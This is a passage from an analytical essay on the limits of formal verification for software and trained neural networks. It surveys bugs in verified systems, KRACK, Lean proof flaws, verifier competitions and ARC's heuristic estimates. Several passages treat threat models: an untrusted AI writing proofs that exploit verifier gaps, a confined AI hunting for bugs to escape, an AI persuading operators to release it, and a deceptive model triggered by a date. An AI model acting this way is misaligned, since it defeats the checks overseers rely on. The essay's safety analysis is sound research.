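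If the multikernel project finishes on time, a verified alternative will arrive about 18 years after the unverified multicore version, and it will use a different design. Some of that delay comes from lack of money, and the seL4 Foundation says more funding could speed up parts of the roadmap. In the meantime, users who needed several cores have had to run the unverified version or choose another kernel.

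## How verified software has failed

Verified systems have crashed, lost data and leaked secrets. A proof establishes that some code meets its specification, provided the trusted computing base works as assumed. When a verified system fails, the fault should therefore lie in code the proof didn't cover, in a false assumption about the hardware or tools, in the specification, or in a proof that nobody properly checked, and there are real examples of each.

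### Bugs in the code around the proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). Distributed systems like these keep copies of data on several servers, and the copies have to stay consistent even if messages get lost or a server crashes. All three systems had machine-checked proofs, but they also relied on an unproved "shim layer" that connects the verified code to the network and the disk.

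| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi discarded its old saved data before the new copy was safely on disk, so a badly timed crash lost both |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success if the prover crashed, even for a program that was plainly wrong |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a photo-sharing example tested the wrong variable, so it always passed |

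None of the bugs was in the protocols the servers use to reach agreement, although these are notoriously hard to implement. The closest was a crash in Verdi, which happened when a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. A function generated from proved code ran out of stack memory, because the proof covered only the function's output and not its memory use.

The other specification bug is more subtle. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so a server asked to add $10 to an account has to ignore the duplicate request. IronFleet's server did so, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the modified server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug.

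The team also read a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the counts directly, since the verified systems were research prototypes with far fewer features. But finding no protocol bugs in the prototypes after months of searching is good evidence that the proofs worked for the parts they covered.

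Compilers allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can run the same tests on all of them. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) introduces Csmith, which writes random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers and compares the results. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

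One of these was CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's front end, which reads the C program and had no proof. One involved this line:

`return -1 <= (1 && x);`

The expression in brackets is either 0 or 1, and −1 is less than both, so the function should always return 1. CompCert's version returned 0, apparently because it compared the values as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295.

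Two more bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the space for that number is 16 bits wide and can't hold anything below −32,768. The model left out this limit because CompCert's developers expected the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject out-of-range numbers, which it did.

Csmith found bugs in the optimising stages of all the other compilers, but none in CompCert's after about six years of processor time. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. In a reply to Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, a reader who is apparently a CompCert developer wrote that Csmith later found cases where CompCert stopped with an internal error. These errors are a nuisance but much less dangerous than wrong code, and they fall outside CompCert's theorem, which covers only programs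 that compile successfully.

### Processors that leak secrets

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of attack that exploit the way processors save time by working ahead.

Suppose a program checks that a requested position is inside a 16-entry table before reading from it. The processor may predict that the check will pass and start reading early. If an attacker requests a position far beyond the end of the table, the processor can briefly read a secret byte there. Suppose the next instruction uses that byte to choose which of 256 blocks of memory to load. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the loaded block stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. The attacker then times a read from each of the 256 blocks, and if block 83 arrives fastest, the secret byte was 83.

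This is a form of Spectre. Meltdown, a more direct attack, let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory in a similar way on many Intel processors, because those processors used the forbidden data before blocking access to it.

Most software proofs use models in which an instruction behind a failed check never runs and there is no cache whose timing an attacker could measure. Proofs that a program computes the right result still held, because the processors discard their wrong guesses. The attacks threatened confidentiality instead. The seL4 proofs had always excluded timing leaks, so the attacks didn't contradict any theorem, but users of affected chips could no longer rely on the kernel alone to keep secrets. Tested software was just as exposed, and ordinary testing had missed the problem for many years.

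### Two Wi-Fi proofs with a gap between them

WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks, starts with a "handshake" in which a phone and an access point exchange four messages to agree on a secret key. They then use the key to encrypt their traffic. In 2005 researchers proved that the handshake produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker tampers with messages. Other researchers had proved that the encryption is secure as long as it never uses the same packet number twice with the same key.

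In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that breaks this condition. The phone installs the key when it receives the third message, then sends an acknowledgement. If the acknowledgement doesn't arrive, the access point sends the third message again, and the phone reinstalls the same key and resets its packet counter to zero. An attacker can cause this by blocking the acknowledgement.

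Let *k* be the stream of bits that the encryption generates from the key and a packet number. The encryption combines a message *m*₁ with *k* to produce *c*₁ = *m*₁ ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. If the packet number resets, a second message gets the same stream, so *c*₂ = *m*₂ ⊕ *k*. Combining the two encrypted messages cancels the stream, so *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂. An attacker who knows or can guess the first message can then work out the second. The flaw was even worse in Android 6, which replaced the key with zeros.

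Both proofs were apparently correct. The key stayed secret, as the 2005 proof had shown it would, but that proof didn't model when or how often a device installs the key. Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) says the flaw took so long to find because nobody had closely examined the two parts together. The standard was also hard for outside researchers to obtain and lacked a formal description of the handshake's states. The post argues that the number of cases in combined protocols grows too quickly for people to analyse them by hand, so machines need to do it. One reader disagreed, arguing that a proof of the combination would have been easy and would have caught the bug if the standards body had asked for one.

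KRACK illustrates a risk for AI proposals that split a system into separately verified parts. Every property that one part needs from another has to appear in at least one part's specification.

### The compression library that passed 105 million runs

Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library, and proved it correct in the proof assistant Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

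In April 2026 a researcher asked a Claude agent to find bugs in lean-zip, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't know about the proofs (kirancodes.me, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it had found two other bugs.

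One bug was in lean-zip's code for opening ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. A ZIP file's header lists the size of its contents, and lean-zip used that number without comparing it to the file's real size. If the header of a 156-byte file listed a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the program tried to allocate that much memory and crashed.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. But a 64-bit number wraps around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a malicious file has a stated size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum should be 2⁶⁴ + 23 but comes out as 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read far more data than that into them, so the data spills into neighbouring memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4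 at the time.

The theorem about compressing and decompressing also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, but attackers supply their own. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a similar limit in another project, where AI wrote proofs of about 600,000 lines for open-source libraries. Each proof covers only the calls made in an existing test program, not everything a user might do with the library.

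### A very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published an invalid proof of the theorem, a few lines long, which Lean marked as correct. The proof relied on a bug that the company had come across while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

The bug was in a function that extracts part of a string of text. If someone asks for a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition of the function gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire original string. Lean could therefore prove both that the piece was empty and that it contained text, depending on the method of evaluation. Any statement can be proved from such a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

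The false proof relied on a flaw outside Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof. It needed an optional shortcut called `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and accepts the answer without having the kernel check the calculation. Using the shortcut means trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and this one's list includes the shortcut, so a careful reader would have noticed it. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory error about three hours after the report and removed the contradiction five days after it.

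The repair was fast and the bug probably did little harm, but a user who only looked for Lean's tick mark would have accepted a false theorem.

### The dispute over verified cryptography

In February 2026 Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who runs the auditing company Symbolic Software, began publishing flaws in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) eventually listed 13 flaws, nine of them in unverified code. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another could make hpke-rs reuse earlier encryption streams, the mistake behind the KRACK attack, because the library counted messages with a 32-bit number that returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages.

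Cryspen's co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan answered that this is where bugs in verified libraries normally turn up. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) cites the record of HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. It has 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years its developers twice found mistakes in its specifications, but users more commonly found bugs in the unproved code that adapts it to different machines, such as its 1,800 lines of C stubs. Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

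Kobeissi responded by reporting three errors in libcrux's specifications and proofs. One was in the specification of a step in ML-KEM, a new encryption standard, that multiplies a number by 3,329, divides by a power of two and rounds to the nearest whole number. Rounding is usually done by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the fraction. The specification instead added 1,664, which is correct for a neighbouring function that divides by 3,329. For an input of 1 and a divisor of 1,024, it gave 4 rather than 3 (3.25 rounded).

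The program rounded correctly, so it didn't match the wrong definition. Anyone who tried to complete the proof would have failed and probably discovered the error. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) therefore seems mistaken in arguing that even a complete proof would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definition.

Nobody had completed the proof, and the build settings made the proof tool accept that part without checking it. The tool also accepted, unchecked, a claim that certain 12-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 4,095, always fit into a single bit. By default it skipped files that were slow to check, including this one, which the project's documentation listed as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that every change must pass verification again before it is added, but Symbolic Software found no automatic check in the project that included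 the slow files.

Both sides have commercial interests, since Cryspen promotes its verified libraries and Symbolic Software later released a competitor to hpke-rs. The three errors were in specifications and a proof, and Symbolic Software itself says that the program was correct where the two specifications were wrong. But Kobeissi was right that users had less assurance than the documentation promised, which matters more if they rely on the proofs instead of their own tests. Symbolic Software (2026) reports that Cryspen fixed two further bugs in March. Kobeissi found the same types of gap in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but also found large differences in how the two projects documented their gaps and ran their proofs.

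If the code and the specification contain the same mistake, the proof succeeds and the mistake goes unnoticed. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives an example from security software written by AI agents. Part of the code for an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version. The code passed every proof, as well as the tests for the smallest version. Only tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

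### When someone looks for the gap on purpose

Proved code has held up very well in these cases, and Fonseca and colleagues offer a good explanation. A bug survives a proof only if developers make one mistake in the program and a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, that hides the first. Suppose one routine in 100 has a bug, and verification misses one bug in 100. If the mistakes are independent, one routine in 10,000 has a bug that verification misses.

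But an adversary who knows about a flaw in the verification can write a bug that the flaw will hide, so the two aren't independent. IronFleet's build tool reported success whenever the prover crashed, and running out of memory could crash the prover. An honest developer would hit this problem only by bad luck, but an adversary could submit a false proof designed to use up the memory. In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, an untrusted AI system writes both the program and the proof, so that system could be the adversary.

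AI systems are already good at finding such gaps. Claude found the overflow in Lean's runtime overnight, and GPT-5.6 helped to find the string bug. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers used an AI scanner to find places where Rust's library wrongly relied on the code or the operating system around it. The researchers wanted the bugs fixed, but a capable AI system confined by verified software could search the same places for a way out, and a single bug might be enough.

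Proofs do leave people with much less to check. According to *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's AI-written proofs about Signal run to 6.5 million lines but rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted definitions. People could review those definitions carefully, though they would probably miss some errors. The interface components that contained the bugs in the three distributed systems were typically only a few hundred lines long.

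A second, independent checker also helps. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built two verified checkers for each proof format, so a mistake in one would show up as a disagreement. But both checkers will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) points out that this applies to decisions about whom or what to trust. If designers draw the boundary of trust in the wrong place, a proof based on it won't reveal the mistake. For example, if the designers of a sealed environment treat messages to its operators as harmless, their proof could remain valid while the AI inside persuades an operator to let it out. Writing the specification at least forces designers to state the boundary early, when others can still object to it.

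## Proving things about a trained neural network

Premise 4 is that the obstacles to proof are at least as strong for AI as for software. The most direct test is to try to prove something about a trained network. A network is a precise mathematical object, and its computation is mostly multiplication, addition and a few simple functions. In that respect it is simpler than an operating-system kernel, but it is usually far larger, and nobody designed its details.

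### The usual question: does the answer stay correct nearby?

Most research on this problem concerns *robustness*. Someone who knows an image classifier's weights can often make it mislabel an image by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers take an image *x*₀ that the network labels correctly and try to prove that the network gives the same label to every image *x* close to *x*₀. "Close" usually means that no pixel value in *x* differs from its value in *x*₀ by more than a small amount ε.

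In one common test, an image consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, and each may change by up to 1 in either direction. Even if we count only whole-number changes, there are up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, possible images, which is far too many to test.

### Interval bounds, worked by hand

The simplest method is *interval bound propagation*. It works through the network layer by layer and calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. Here is a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

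- *h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)
- *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)
- *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The ReLU function, max(0, *z*), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the label is correct as long as the output *y* is greater than 1. At *x*₁ = 4 and *x*₂ = 2, *y* is 6 − 2 = 4, so the label is correct. The table shows what happens if each input can change by up to 0.5 or up to 1.

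| | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 3.5 to 4.5 | 3 to 5 |
| *x*₂ | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1 to 3 |
| *h*₁ | 5 to 7 | 4 to 8 |
| *h*₂ | 1 to 3 | 0 to 4 |
| Calculated bounds on *y* | 2 to 6 | 0 to 8 |
| True range of *y* | 3 to 5 | 2 to 6 |

For ε = 0.5, the calculated bounds prove that the label stays correct. For ε = 1, the label also stays correct, but the proof fails because the lower bound is 0. To get that bound, we subtracted the highest *h*₂ from the lowest *h*₁, which can't occur together because *h*₁ is lowest when *x*₁ is 3 and *h*₂ is highest when *x*₁ is 5.

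The problem gets worse with depth. Suppose each further layer takes the sum and difference of the two values before it. With ε = 0.5, the calculated ranges after one, two, three and four layers are 2, 4, 8 and 16 wide, while the true ranges are 2, 2, 4 and 4 wide.

Better methods keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. In this example, *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which gives the exact range. But this formula holds only while both hidden units stay positive. If a unit's input could have either sign, the unit's graph has a bend, and no single linear formula fits. The tool can then enclose the bend between straight lines, which loosens the bounds again, or treat the two sides as separate cases.

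### Why exact checking is hard

Splitting into cases eventually gives an exact answer, because the network is linear within each case. But each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a solver that avoids most of this splitting. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver lets a unit's input and output disagree temporarily, repairs the disagreements as it goes, and splits a unit into cases only if it has to. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. No known method can check every such network in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and finding one would also give fast methods for a huge family of other hard problems.

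*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the field's annual competition that consists of logic puzzles turned into networks. Each puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C". If we write true as 1 and false as 0, this clause fails only when A and B are 0 and C is 1. The unit max(0, C − A − B) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. A network that adds up one such unit per clause counts the failed clauses, and a few more units can exclude inputs between 0 and 1. Determining whether the count can reach zero therefore solves the puzzle.

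NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and real cases can be much easier. In 2026 four tools solved all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. Progress has been even more impressive on ACAS Xu, the prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system that Katz and colleagues used as their test. The original checks of its 45 small networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks, usually in a few seconds and always within 116 seconds.

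### What the best tools can check in 2026

The table gives results for five of the competition's benchmarks. A tool settles a question by either proving the property or finding an input that violates it.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per question | Settled by the overall winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
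| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

Across the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. This is a high rate, but researchers proposed the questions with the tools' abilities in mind, so they are not a random sample of what people might want to know. The winning team proposed several of the benchmarks itself. On the other hand, each tool ran on one rented machine with at most one graphics processor, so more hardware would let it settle somewhat more questions.

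The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its verification questions allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers matter more here because language models are transformers too. They are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16 and much harder to verify, even though their designers made them easier to check by using only two or three layers and replacing one standard component. They label only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

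The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. But the benchmark's creators had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that approved everything would get a perfect score. ACT also gave incorrect results on ten questions elsewhere in the competition, so the winner's 61.5 percent is a more believable measure of what is possible.

Leading developers seldom publish the size of their models, but a model with a trillion weights would be about 7,000 times as large as VGG-16 and 13 million times as large as the bigger of the two transformers. A proof for a network that large would still cover only inputs close to one particular input.

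The runner-up, Vibecheck, scored 97 percent as many points as the winner. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. AI may therefore improve these methods quickly, although Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques.

### What robustness costs, and what it leaves out

Developers can train a network so that it is easier to verify, but it then tends to be less accurate, even when the proof covers only tiny changes to the input. Ladner and colleagues report figures for such classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. If each pixel value can change by up to two steps out of 255, the standard version labels 83.5 percent of unaltered test images correctly and is provably robust on 66.0 percent. If the pixel values can change by up to eight steps, the figures fall to 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Networks trained only for accuracy have for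 years labeled more than 95 percent of the unaltered images correctly.

Making the first of these networks wider raised its accuracy to 85.4 percent but lowered its proved robustness to 60.3 percent. The share of questions that the verifier couldn't settle in 1,000 seconds rose from 6.6 to 14.3 percent. Width made much less difference for the two other pairs of networks.

The sentence classifiers are more relevant to the harms people worry about. One is meant to recognise when users ask a chatbot whether it is a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. Researchers generate rewordings of the sentence, draw the smallest box that contains the lists for all the rewordings, and ask whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The winning tool proved this for 418 boxes and found a counterexample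 in the other 662.

A counterexample might be a list of numbers that no real sentence produces. A proof doesn't cover rewordings outside the box, and it applies only to the small classifier, not to the language model that produces its input.

The verifiers also have bugs and limitations. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. Many tools also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but in practice networks round at every step, so a result very close to a boundary can change with the hardware or software. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check, as proof assistants already do.

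### Attempts on language models

The largest recent attempt on language models used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, in versions with 124 million and 355 million parameters. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to certify that parts of the model keep behaving the same way when the numbers that represent each word change slightly. For the larger version, they certified 41.1 percent of cases, taking about 45 minutes per example. A search for counterexamples suggested that the behavior could hold in as many as 90.9 percent of cases.

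These certificates are weaker than they sound. They cover only changes of about 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different token (a word or piece of a word), so they don't cover replacing even one word. Beyond the first layer, the method relies on an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor, so the result is not strictly a proof.

The work is still a useful check on interpretability. Earlier researchers had identified two of GPT-2's attention heads, components that move information between words, as detectors of repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences with a repeated name. When they allowed for very small changes to the input, they could certify one head's behaviour on all 60 sentences but the other's on only one. An explanation based on individual inputs may therefore fail for nearly identical inputs.

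*BlockCert* (2025) certifies separate blocks of real language models, but explicitly claims no formal guarantee for all possible inputs. It has to assume that small errors in one block don't grow as they pass through the next.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

The methods described so far require no understanding of how a network does its task. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and colleagues, tests whether such understanding helps. The team tried to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of very small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a short list.

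Suppose the list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63. We could get the exact accuracy by running the network on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists. But if we know that the network works by giving the most attention to the largest number and then copying it, we might need to check only how much more attention a larger number gets than a smaller one from each possible position, which involves about 64³, or 262,000, combinations. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so a proof that covers them all has to use some structure of this kind.

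A shorter proof usually gives a weaker guarantee. Each shortcut replaces an exact calculation with a worst-case bound, so the accuracy we can prove falls further below the network's actual accuracy. This gap is smaller when the proof is based on a more faithful explanation of how the network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations. A good explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof.

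Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle "compounding structureless errors". Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which could raise or lower the right answer's lead by 1. If the effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 10. But a proof has to allow for the case where all 100 lower the lead. If the lead is 50, the network will almost never make a mistake, but we can't prove it. With 10,000 such effects, the typical total is 100 and the worst case is 10,000, so the gap between the two widens as networks grow.

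The experiment used one-layer transformers that lacked some standard parts, on a task that can be defined in one sentence. The team says its evidence that understanding shortens proofs is preliminary.

### Estimates instead of proofs

One response is to give up on worst-case guarantees. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, wants to use a network's structure to estimate how it will behave, without proving the estimate correct. Such *heuristic explanations* treat effects as unrelated unless there is a known reason to think they are related.

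The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If we know from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. We would need about 10¹⁸ random tests of the whole system to estimate that probability directly, but only about three million to estimate the three probabilities separately. But if the independence assumption is wrong and all three conditions have the same cause, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

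Proofs about a trained network would help most with rare failures. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests would probably never trigger the bad behaviour. However, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that work on certifying transformers has mostly concerned robustness.

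ARC's goal is to match sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. Given the same computing time, an estimate derived from the weights should be at least as accurate. This allows a direct comparison between understanding a network and testing it.

ARC's method resembles interval propagation, but it carries averages, variances and higher-order correlations from layer to layer instead of worst-case ranges. In the small network above, suppose each input varies independently and evenly by up to 0.5 in either direction, so its variance is 1/12. Then *h*₁ and *h*₂ each have a variance of 1/6 and are uncorrelated, so *y* has a variance of 1/3. This is the exact variance of 2*x*₂, whereas the interval method gave a range twice as wide as the real one.

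*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) compares the squared error of its method with that of sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. The reported results are for simple networks with random weights and 256 units per layer.

| Hidden layers | Estimate from the weights, compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Error about 1,000 times smaller |
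| 4 | Error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Error larger than sampling's in the most detailed version |

The team also proved that for a fixed depth, and under some technical conditions, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width. The method did especially well on rare events. With as much computation as 5,695 random tests, it estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 percent, while sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for events that rare.

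Analysis clearly outperformed testing here, but on networks that nobody would use. The weights were random and the inputs followed a simple mathematical distribution, whereas training creates the kind of structure that the method assumes is absent. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another, the results were slightly worse than with ordinary training. Counting operations also makes the method look faster than measuring its running time would, because minor steps take up most of that time.

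By the end of 2025, ARC had made only partial progress on trained networks, using networks with two layers of weights in which only the second layer was trained. Wu and colleagues still list trained networks as a key challenge. To separate structure from chance, they expect to need a record of how training shaped the weights. ARC's executive director calls the research "an ambitious bet" in the post *Returning to ARC*.

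If the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) approach works, developers who use it might still keep pace. ARC hopes to build an explanation while the network trains, for no more than the cost of training itself. It calls this an alignment tax of 100 percent and "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". A competitive developer may disagree, though the added cost would come once per model and not with each use. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. It would make train-first development safer, but it wouldn't give designers the understanding that MIRI wanted.

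### No separate parts and no description of the task

A trained network usually has no clearly separate parts to limit the quadratic growth of proofs. Typically, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, so two layers of 256 units each share 65,536 connections. The units may not have separate jobs either. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the hope of reading a network's weights like a computer program, and says the main obstacle is that a single neuron can contribute to several unrelated features, depending on the context. Even if Cammarata is right that this is now uncommon, a proof would still have to cover how all the neurons interact.

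Most networks also lack a specification. Nobody has a formula that determines from the pixels whether a picture contains a cat, which is one reason researchers settle for proving that the network's answer doesn't change when the image changes slightly. Such a robustness proof relies on a person having labelled the original image correctly. For a new, unlabelled image, it shows only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct.

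Verification works much better on networks with a precise task. One set of benchmarks contains networks of up to 37 million parameters that help run databases and video streaming. Typical requirements are that a prediction stays within a given distance of the correct value, or that a larger input never produces a smaller output. The winning tool proved all 194 requirements. Engineers could write these requirements before training began because they already knew what a correct answer was.

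## Specifying safety in the physical and social world

Engineers can state exactly what a database should return, but nobody can state with the same precision which molecules will make people ill or which advice will hurt them. This would be a problem even if proofs took no effort, because a proof requires a precise statement of what is to be proved.

Andrew Dickson made this the centre of a 2024 critique of the proposals for provably safe systems and guaranteed safe AI. Dickson accepted that AI will probably help find proofs, but argued that the hardest work comes earlier, in modelling the world and specifying what counts as safe. Nora Ammann, who now directs Safeguarded AI, replied to Dickson and other critics in 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann argues that the approach deserves serious investment, but does not claim that it will definitely succeed.

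### Dickson's objections

A proof is about symbols, so it can show that a drone's program never orders a descent below ten metres, but the drone may still fall if its battery fails or a bird hits it. Dickson considers self-driving cars a good test of what is possible, because lives depend on them and companies have spent heavily on them. Their engineers use formal methods, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

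The most serious threats from AI also involve people and other living things, which are much harder to model than a drone. One such threat is misinformation from chatbots. Readers can repost an answer anywhere, and even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

Even a perfect model needs data about the situation it starts from. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that perfect physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of human cells. They suggest inferring such facts from data and leaving a wide margin for error.

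Finally, a buyer has to know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. A factory might have made a faulty chip, or someone might have added a hidden circuit. People who use a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems would require intensive and continuous inspection.

### How much of a Mars landing depends on software

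Dickson's main example is NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. In Dickson's account, a formal tool called PropCheck guaranteed that bugs would not make the lander's onboard software fail, but it could not guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of it.

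The proof covered less than this. *Formal Verification Ensures the Perseverance Rover Lands Safely on Mars* (Hupcey and Campbell) reports that engineers used PropCheck alongside simulation to check the logic of a chip in one navigation system, which compared camera images with stored pictures of the ground during the descent. Campbell works for Siemens, which sells PropCheck, and so has no obvious reason to understate what the tool did.

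The 20 percent comes from *A Study on Mars Probe Failures* (Biswal and Annavarapu, 2021), which sorts lost Mars probes by cause. It attributes 9 percent of losses to software flaws and another 9 percent to programming errors, which together account for six of the 35 probes in its table. This is a share of past losses, many of them Soviet probes from the 1960s and 1970s, not an estimate of the risk to a modern mission.

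The share also depends on which probes we count. Nine of the 35 never had a chance to work because they were lost with another spacecraft or never separated from it. If we leave these out and count only launches since 1990, the table lists software as the cause of four of the eight losses. One of the four, the loss of the Beagle 2 lander, is doubtful. The table lists a programming error, but images released in 2015 showed the lander on the surface with its solar panels only partly open. With so few cases, we can say little more than that software causes a substantial minority of failures, or perhaps half.

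Dickson's argument doesn't need an exact figure. Another reason to accept it is that many software failures are failures of specification. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* classifies 55 incidents, most of them in aerospace. Only ten were traditional programming or computing errors. In 22, the program lacked code for the situation it met. For example, the Mars Polar Lander shut down its engine too early because its software wrongly detected a landing. Such a program can meet its specification and still fail if the specification doesn't cover the situation.

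### A model can be true without being exact

Ammann agrees that these guarantees are about a model and that no model matches the world perfectly. But anything we prove for every case in a model is also true in reality if the model is a *sound over-approximation*, meaning that it allows everything that could really happen and possibly some things that couldn't.

Ammann gives the example of a model that shows a temperature is below 50 degrees without giving its exact value. Suppose, similarly, that an AI system controls the charging of a large battery that must stay below 60 degrees. The thermometer reads 38 and is accurate to within 2 degrees, so the battery is at 40 degrees or less. Engineers have also found that the battery can't warm by more than 1 degree a minute, whatever the AI does.

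| Minutes since the reading | Highest temperature in the model | Actual temperature | Can we prove it is below 60? |
|---|---|---|---|
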